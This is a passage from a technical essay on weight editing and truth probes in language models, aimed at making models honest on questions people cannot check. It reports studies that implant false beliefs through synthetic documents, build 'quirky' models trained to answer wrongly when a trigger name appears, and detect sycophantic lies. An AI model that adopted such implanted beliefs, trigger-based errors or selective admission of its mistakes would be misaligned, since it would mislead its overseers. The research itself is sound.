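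θ′ = θ + λ(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Much of what both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples, should cancel out, as shared content does in a contrast pair. The developer needs examples of each behaviour, such as flattering and candid replies, and can take them from questions that people can judge. The developer hopes that fine-tuning on these examples will change a general disposition, but it may change only how the model handles questions of that sort. The edit would then do little on hard questions.

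Someone also has to choose λ. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) evaluates the subtraction of a task vector by how far accuracy falls on the target task while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task. Both measurements need labels, so λ is hard to choose for hard cases that lack them, as is steering strength.

Task vectors also allow analogies, which seem made for missing labels. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) describes how to build a vector for a task T that has no training data by combining three others:

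τ(T) = τ(A) + τ(B) − τ(C)

A developer who has no answers to hard physics questions could estimate a vector for hard physics by taking the vector for easy physics and adding the difference between the vectors for hard and easy chemistry. They would still need labels for hard chemistry, and the method assumes that a rise in difficulty changes the weights in much the same way in both subjects.

Another option is to remove a direction from the weights. If u is a unit vector along an unwanted property, replacing W with (I − uuᵀ)W removes the component along u from that matrix's output. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) presents ProFS, which removes several such directions for toxicity. It finds them by subtracting the activations of non-toxic sentences from those of paired toxic ones, taking out the component that all sentences share, and choosing the directions along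 which the remaining differences are largest.

ProFS is unusually tolerant of bad labels. Its directions depend on each difference t only through the matrix ttᵀ, which is the same for t and −t, so mixing up which sentence of a pair was toxic doesn't change them. It can change a difference in means. In the earlier worked example for honesty, the two differences were (1, 8) and (5, 0), with an average of (3, 4). Swapping the labels of the second pair would change the average to (−2, 4), but the sum of the two ttᵀ matrices would stay the same.

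A developer could apply this method to open questions by collecting pairs of conflicting answers, knowing that one answer in each pair is right but not which. However, if the resulting direction separates true answers from false ones, removing it makes the model worse at telling them apart. Removal works for toxicity because the developer is happy to lose the whole direction. To push the model towards the true end instead, the developer must know which end that is, and the method tolerates swapped labels because it ignores this. The pairs must also differ mainly in the property of interest, which is easier to arrange for rude sentences than for rival answers to a research question.

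A developer can also train an edit on easy examples. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) trains on simple statements, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and tests whether the model recalls the fact in different contexts. It strictly limits how much the model may forget, and suggests that fine-tuning methods that can change less of the model may work better here. The training statement for a fact still contains the answer. To edit behaviour, the developer must provide examples of the desired behaviour on easy cases, and the edit must generalise beyond them.

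*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) lets some edits describe the wanted behaviour, such as a more positive attitude to a topic, without giving an input and output. The method stores the description and leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so it isn't strictly a weight edit. Separately trained components decide when the description applies and how to respond when it does. They can learn this easily enough from examples for sentiment, but an instruction to answer correctly would give them no information about which answer is correct.

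### Does knowing where a fact is help to edit it?

As with steering, a developer has to choose a layer, and it would help if inspecting the model revealed the right one.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They ran a model on a prompt about a fact, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually stopped it from giving the correct answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activation at one token and layer. A larger rise in the probability of the correct answer meant that the activation held more information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking in the middle layers, whereas restoring attention outputs at that token recovered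 only 1.6. They therefore chose to edit MLPs in the middle layers.

Hase and colleagues tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

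The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed, which is evidence against the idea that facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

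ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. The failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, another dataset and other editing methods, including fine-tuning. Across all the kinds of edit they tested, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the true answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, an edit with little practical use.

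Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up in the residual stream over several layers, and an edit at one layer can add enough to override what the others contribute. As they put it, "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping whole layers of a transformer badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters the stream does matter.

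*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse inference, in which researchers change a component, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. It argues that a fair test has to consider the best possible intervention at a location. If Hase and colleagues are right about overriding, a successful edit on its own is weak evidence of location, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

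Causal tracing is also awkward to use when the correct answer is unknown, because it measures the probability of that answer. A developer could trace the model's own answer instead, but this would show only where the model computes that answer. A more useful result is that an edit's success depended mostly on the layer and little on the individual fact, so a developer could choose the layer using facts with known answers and keep it for other edits. However, Hase and colleagues tested only short factual statements, and they caution that other kinds of knowledge and larger models may behave differently.

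### Would readable neurons make better edits?

Recent work on neurons has renewed hope that understanding a model's internals will help people edit it. A neuron's activation is one number in the key, and the matching column of W is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. The first edit in the worked example changed one such column. If each neuron had one clear function, a developer might be able to predict what an edit would affect.

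*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the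 largest. A person would struggle to read that many neurons before an edit, however clear each one is.

In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view of single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, but it can still contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so changing its output to correct one fact could disturb the other. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represented related concepts. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. This fits the idea that an edit at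 one layer can override information from another, and may ease the difficulty that Hase and colleagues saw.

Reading neurons has so far been more useful for inspecting changes to a model's weights than for designing them, and no published result yet appears to show that it produces better weight edits. The nearest evidence comes from steering. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced single reasoning steps to small sets of neurons and changed the model's output by steering them. Editing a faulty step could in principle improve answers that nobody can check, but someone would first have to recognise the step as faulty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that vectors taken from single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, without needing labelled examples.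 They also used neurons to examine models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

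## Do weight edits generalize, and what do they damage?

Suppose a developer edits a model to say that the standard oven temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this false fact to test how thoroughly models adopt what developers write into them. If the edit works well, related answers should change too. A recipe in Celsius should call for about 232°C, and a program for a smart oven should heat it to 450°F. Most answers, such as the freezing point of water, should stay the same.

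The usual tests only partly measure how well weight edits generalize and what they damage. Yang and colleagues define efficacy, generalization and specificity by comparing the probabilities of two answers, and measure general ability separately.

| Test | Example | Result the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The standard temperature for baking a cake is" | 450°F is more probable than 350°F |
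| Generalization | "To bake a cake, heat the oven to" | 450°F is more probable than 350°F |
| Specificity | "Water freezes at" | 32°F is more probable than 450°F |
| General ability | Ordinary text, coding problems, science questions | Scores stay close to the unedited model's |

An edit can pass the efficacy and generalization tests even if the model gives both temperatures a low probability. Both tests also check for the same words, so a model could pass by linking "cake" to "450°F" without being able to use the new fact in any other way.

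### Do the consequences follow?

Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yao and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods did badly on questions that combine the new fact with another one, such as a question asking for the cake's temperature in Celsius. Cohen and colleagues then built a dataset, RippleEdits, and found that the methods generally struggled to produce ripple effects.

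Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. Yang and colleagues used their method, FisherEdit, to make 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, then tested it on RippleEdits, which also checks other facts about the edited subject. For the facts that should not have changed, the old answer remained more probable than the edit target in only 42% of cases, compared with 73% on CounterFact.

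Many consequences are merely probable, so a good test has to specify how far each probability should move. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built an artificial world in which they could calculate this. They generated sentences from a public database, with added rules such as that people's education influences their occupation. They trained a small language model on these sentences from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which updates its probabilities exactly as probability theory requires and so served as an ideal reasoner. For a person's occupation, it computes

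P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

summing over the schools the person may have attended. In an invented case, 70% of graduates from school A become architects, but only 10% of those from school B. Someone who certainly attended A is an architect with probability 0.7. If an edit makes B 95% probable and leaves 5% for A, this should fall to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with rank-one changes to its MLP matrices. The edited model gave the new fact almost every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit changed the university Grace Stone Coates had attended, the model should have changed its answer about her occupation from Hollywood producer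 to politician, but it didn't.

The result may not apply to current models. The model tested had only 83 million parameters, and its probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent even before the edits. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

Outside an artificial world, nobody knows exactly how an ideal reasoner would answer. If a developer edits a model to classify a newly discovered species as a vertebrate, the model's estimate of the probability that the species is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. An edit that only denies a claim, such as that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street, can leave many alternatives open. So even when developers know a fact, they may not know the correct answers to questions about its consequences.

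Hase and colleagues also point out that as models improve, their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where people struggle most to label the answer or its consequences. Yet nearly all tests of editing involve changing true answers to false ones, and earlier work found this easier than correcting mistakes.

### Shortcuts from subject to answer

An edited model may link a subject to the edit target while ignoring the words that connect them. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negation. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then had the edited model complete a sentence stating what her mother tongue is not, where "English" would be the only wrong answer.

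Liu and colleagues tried nine editing methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, making 2,000 edits per dataset. On CounterFact, the edited models produced the edit target for 96% to 98% of ordinary prompts, but also for 67% to 77% of negated prompts. On zsRE, they produced it for 83% to 89% of negated prompts. In the reverse test, when the researchers edited in the statement that a person's mother tongue is *not* English, the models usually gave "English" as the mother tongue anyway.

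These methods change the value stored under the subject's last token, which probably explains part of the failure. A transformer processes text from left to right, so at "Darrieux" it has not yet reached "is" or "is not" and retrieves the same altered value either way. Only the computation at later tokens can take the negation into account.

This failure was less common on another dataset, WikiCounterfact, where the same methods repeated the edit target for only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, although the edits also succeeded less often. The edits may not be responsible for every error, since an unedited model might also complete some negated sentences with "French", and the main results don't include one for comparison.

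Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 93% of the CounterFact prompts with the edit target, but classified only 37% of the resulting statements correctly. In the cake example, such a model would often fill in 450°F and then label the completed sentence false.

Ye and colleagues found evidence of the same shortcut with a different test. After making MEMIT edits to a Llama model, they asked it about another property of the edited subject. The model gave the edit target a higher probability than the correct answer in 73% of cases, compared with 2% before editing. For example, if an edit changed a cake's baking temperature to 450°F, a model with this fault might also answer "450°F" when asked how long the cake takes to bake.

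### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

Slocum and colleagues test for more than whether a model can repeat an implanted fact. They define belief depth as how closely the fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and they measure it in three ways.

Generality means that the model uses the fact even when a question doesn't mention it. For the cake fact, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Robustness means that the model keeps the fact when challenged. The researchers told models that recent training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.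 To test internal representations, they trained a probe on true and false statements about general knowledge, then checked whether it classified the implanted claim as true and the original one as false.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B. Some were plausible recent events, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. For each one, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true and what follows from it. These paragraphs settle some of the consequences that a single sentence stating the fact would leave open.

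They then compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to write these into the model's weights. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with the description, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages, mixed together.

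| Measure | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Robustness | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Standard truth probe | Strong | Weak | Strong |

The strong results don't extend to the least plausible facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

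AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect of a fact into the model without the rest, and editing in more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. Slocum and colleagues found it hard to fit a connected story into edits that link one subject to one object. A short claim that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48% doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer claim mixes the surrounding words into the key. The comparison was also demanding for AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts, while the synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact.

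The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. When Slocum and colleagues trained on the same number of paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect consequences. A model seems better able to use the cake fact in a maintenance budget if its training documents present the fact in many settings.

Even the synthetic documents left traces. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model represents the detected claims as false, since the probes may have picked up on the style of the documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does. Training also made models sometimes mention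 the implanted topic in answers to barely related questions. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each document with a tag reduced this side effect but did not remove it.

All of these deeply held beliefs were false, yet extra reasoning rarely led the models to reject them, and larger models held them at least as firmly as smaller ones. Implanting worked better when the model had already assigned the false answer a higher probability. These results are worrying for hard cases, where wrong answers are often plausible. If overseers made a mistake about an open question and trained a model on documents that assumed it, the model might defend the mistake.

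### Many models fit the same edit

Ye and colleagues give a general reason why success on the edited prompt guarantees little on other prompts, known as the problem of identifiability. An edit specifies the output only for certain texts. Two models can match that specification perfectly and disagree about any other text, so the edit alone doesn't identify the model the developer wanted.

The small matrix from the worked edit shows how it arises. Every matrix with rows (0, *a*) and (1, *b*) maps the edited key (1, 0) to the wanted output (0, 1), but maps the key (0, 1) to (*a*, *b*). ROME's formula gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, while the edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) gives *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25. Both edits give the same output for the edited key, so we can't tell which is better by testing that key alone.

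An edit's effects beyond the edited prompts depend on the method's inductive biases, which determine the solution it reaches when many would fit. Developers choose some of these biases deliberately, such as which layer to edit, and introduce others by accident. Most later methods copied a high learning rate of 0.5 from ROME and MEMIT, which makes the optimiser take large steps when it searches for the new value. Ye and colleagues found that this pushed the values far outside the range a model normally produces. Lowering the rate to 0.01 made MEMIT do better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a variant with three added groups of constraints against overfitting. Both learning rates satisfied the edit's objective equally well, so developers could not have chosen between them by looking only at the edited prompts.

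A developer who has labels for other cases can work around this problem by trying several edits and keeping the one that generalizes best. The developer can also add the consequences to the training examples, which is roughly what varied synthetic documents do. Neither option is available for hard cases. Suppose a developer edits a model to admit its mistakes, using examples that people can check. A model that admits all its mistakes would fit those examples, and so would one that admits only the mistakes people could find. The developer would be relying on the method's biases to favour the first model, and couldn't test whether they do so for mistakes people can't find.

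The argument applies equally to fine-tuning and any other training on a limited set of examples. Models often generalize well from such training, so an edit may carry over to new cases even without a guarantee. Evidence that it does has to come from somewhere other than the edited cases.

### Reasoning can supply the consequences

Ye and colleagues also found that edits generalize much better than the older tests suggested. Those tests usually had a model complete a sentence, so it had to produce the consequence of the edit immediately. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited chat models two-step questions as ordinary user messages and let them answer freely. Another model graded how well the answers agreed with the new fact, and Ye and colleagues converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

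ROME edits raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 3 to 55 and Mistral-7B's from 5 to 65. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 66. Its results were close to all or nothing, with 57% of answers getting full marks and 24% getting none. In 81% of the correct answers, it worked through the new fact before taking the second step.

The edit therefore doesn't have to include every fact that follows from it, because a model that recalls 450°F can convert it to Celsius as it would any other temperature. This may be why the results differ so much from the 1% that Hase and colleagues measured in a tiny model that had to answer directly. More capable models also scored higher after MEMIT edits, from 47 for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to about 60 for Qwen3.5-9B, though four models are too few to establish a trend. The same editing methods still produced the subject shortcut, so a model might reason well from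 the new temperature in one answer and repeat it where it doesn't belong in another.

This suggests that fact edits could help with some hard questions. If a model gets an open question wrong because it relies on a false premise that people can check, correcting the premise could improve the answer without anyone having to label it. But the rest of the model's reasoning would have to be sound, and the experiments used only questions with known answers.

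### Damage from many edits

A developer may want to correct hundreds of facts, but each edit alters weights that earlier edits and unrelated abilities depend on. Yang and colleagues applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, then tested the final model on all of them. ROME and MEMIT work well for a single edit, but after the full series the new answer was more probable than the old one for only 34% of the edited prompts with ROME and 48% with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit and FisherEdit, it was more probable for over 99%.

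FisherEdit penalises changes to a weight more heavily if the model's predictions are sensitive to that weight. Yang and colleagues estimate this sensitivity from 1,000 exam questions with known answers, though 50 worked nearly as well. The method needs a few labels, but they can come from easy cases.

One measure of general damage was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text. With FisherEdit, it rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. It rose more with AlphaEdit and two other methods, RECT and PRUNE. AlphaEdit and RECT also lost noticeable accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while FisherEdit's scores stayed stable. AlphaEdit had still kept nearly all its edits, so a high efficacy score is weak evidence that a model's general ability is intact.

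### From facts to behaviour

All of these results concern facts. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead edited a behaviour, reciting passages from training data. They changed what selected neurons add to the residual stream, which made the model less likely to produce certain tokens of a passage. The developer has to know which passage is unwanted but doesn't need to supply a replacement.

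Hakimi and colleagues tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite. With at most five neuron updates per passage, the model still recited 15% of them when it always chose the most probable next token. They recovered 24% when they generated 21 outputs per passage in various ways, so the first test alone would have overstated how well the edit worked.

Broad tests also missed side effects. An edit for one passage changed accuracy on general tasks by less than 0.4 percentage points. But when Hakimi and colleagues tested other sentences that called for one of the suppressed tokens, the edits disrupted 19% of those the model had previously completed correctly.

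Applying the edits one after another caused damage that grew suddenly. Perplexity started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of 1.3 after 50 passages, but by 53 after 100. Accuracy on a factual question test fell by 15 percentage points. The damage depended heavily on the order of the edits. After 100 passages, one order had added only 1.5 to perplexity and another had added 108. A developer who checked the model after 50 edits would have had little warning of the damage the next 50 could do. A competing method, REVS, raised perplexity by 2.1 on average but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 4% for the first method.

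Damage from successive edits therefore isn't limited to facts, though this evidence covers only one kind of behaviour in one model. The identifiability argument also applies beyond facts, because it depends only on how few cases an edit specifies. The figures for negation are harder to apply, because that shortcut arises in methods that store a new value under a subject, and an edit that subtracts a task vector or removes a direction has no subject. Such an edit might tie the behaviour to the topic or wording of its examples, but we can't tell from the tests on facts how often this happens.

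We should be similarly careful with the results on belief depth. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, not values or other normative beliefs. Their finding about varied documents suggests that varied examples might also help change a behaviour, but this would need testing. The encouraging results on two-step questions may be the least likely to transfer to behaviours. A model can recall a new fact and use it as one step in its reasoning, whereas a tendency to answer honestly has to affect how it handles each new question, including those that nobody can check.

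## Does a direction for truth found on easy questions hold on hard ones?

To make a model honest on hard questions, a developer needs a way to find out what it represents as true. One hope is that the model represents truth the same way on every kind of question. The developer could then find the direction for truth using statements that anyone can check, such as "Paris is in France", and read the same direction when the model answers an open question in biology. A high score would suggest that the model represents its answer as true, although the answer could still be wrong.

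Li and colleagues found that a direction that detects a property well may still steer poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much that behaviour depended on the information. A probe that works on hard questions could therefore help a developer notice falsehoods, even if adding its direction to the activations did not make the answers truer.

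### Fitting a probe to simple statements

With labels, a developer can fit a probe to a model's activations at the last token of easy true and false statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and Spanish translations. Their probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes were finding something the model had learned in pretraining.

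They then tested the probes on other kinds of text. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but passed on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, which is a low threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia questions, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

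Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's answers. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, of which 55% were correct, and kept those that the probe scored as more likely true than false. This left 80% of the answers, and 64% of these were correct. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct, but almost two thirds of the wrong answers were kept.

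A probe can also score high because of how the statements are worded. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve without the model's activations. Garg tested four influential probing studies this way, one of them about truth, and found that the text alone largely explained some of the studies' claims.

A more basic problem is that language models learn from text written by people. Bao and colleagues suggest that their probes probably capture an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. The two nearly always agree on easy statements, so the labels can't separate them. They differ when experts share a mistake about a hard question, and the easy training data doesn't determine which of the two the probe's output will match.

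### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair by answering it once with "Yes" and once with "No".

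The method records the activation for each half of the pair. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply learn which word came last. Finally, it trains a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

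L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Training minimizes the probe's average loss, which has two terms that don't use the correct answers. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes at least one of the probabilities close to zero.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after Burns and colleagues corrected for any general preference for one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Adding examples with wrong answers to the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

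The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They also describe how this could in principle be settled without labels, using statements joined by "and".

### Other properties satisfy the same loss

Suppose the prompt about cats also mentions that a character called Alice thinks the answer is "No". The table shows the loss for four probes that respond to different things.

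| What the probe detects | *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Whether Alice agrees with it | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whether it is about animals | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

The loss rules out a probe for the question's topic, because the topic is the same for both statements. It doesn't distinguish truth from Alice's agreement, since each takes opposite values on the two statements. A probe for truth and a probe for Alice's agreement would have equal losses even if Alice were right about some questions and wrong about others.

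In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in general that any property *h* of a question that is either 0 or 1 gives a probe with the lowest possible loss. Set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss becomes [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. Weight edits have the same identifiability problem, and here too the method's inductive biases determine which solution training reaches. The proof doesn't show that training will find a wrong property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

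In one experiment, the questions asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the experimenters added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes had learned to sort the prompts by the added word. When the experimenters instead inserted a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, the probes predicted her opinion. They may only have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

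In a subtler experiment, the prompts included examples of Alice sorting texts by topic, but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. In the examples, she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they were still accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods were mostly unaffected, though they had failed in the earlier experiments.

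Better consistency tests might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would exclude other people's beliefs. Those beliefs are also fairly consistent, and representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict internet text. Burns had suggested that only a few properties in a model would behave like truth, so people could go through them and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Labels avoid this difficulty on easy questions, but they record what people think is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true.

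### Reading truth from models that give wrong answers

Truth directions would be most useful in a model that represents the correct answer internally but doesn't output it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) built such models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The paper made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight pretrained models and twelve datasets.

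They measured difficulty differently for each dataset, for example by the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. They called the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard, then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe therefore had to work on harder questions and not depend on the answers the model had learned to give Bob.

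The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an average AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered about 75% of the gap between the two. Results varied between datasets, and it recovered only 40% of the gap on a set of science questions.

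Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, which is possible because the method needs no labels. They concluded that these unsupervised methods did not benefit directly from being unsupervised. The methods' more useful property was that their probes rarely switched to following the model's output in Bob's contexts. Probes trained with labels did so more often when they read the later layers.

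These results are among the best evidence that a direction found on easy questions can also work on hard ones. But the largest model had 12 billion parameters, and the hard questions often just involved a larger sum or a less populous city. Bob's errors also followed simple rules, so it is unclear whether a probe would work as well on the more varied mistakes of an ordinary model.

### Harder questions can have a different direction

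In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject the same and increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their simplest statements placed one city in a country. Harder ones claimed, for instance, that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. They also used equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single facts about cities also worked well on negated facts and pairs of facts if they read a late enough layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe could be almost perfect on affirmative statements but rank almost all false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. A developer who tested only affirmative statements would have missed this problem, but testing a few negated ones would have revealed it without any labels for hard questions.

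Truth was harder to read from the model's activations when claims required counting. A probe trained on claims about two cities scored 0.57 on claims about five, only a little better than guessing, while a new probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about which five-city claims were true, but the direction learned from two-city claims missed most of it. Truth was harder to read even with three cities. With two, the model could check each city separately without counting.

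Probes also transferred poorly on arithmetic. One trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The direction may not be the only problem, because even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on them when the prompt included a question about whether the equation was correct. The model may not have worked out the answer by the last token, in which case no direction could separate correct equations from incorrect ones well.

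Adding the question "Is the following correct?" and a cue to answer also turned the truth direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

Truth directions can differ between kinds of truth even when the questions are equally easy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including facts, logical inferences and events in fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

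A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. A general direction therefore existed, but training on one kind of statement had not found it. Such a direction seems more useful for detecting truth than for steering. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along a general direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth raised it slightly.

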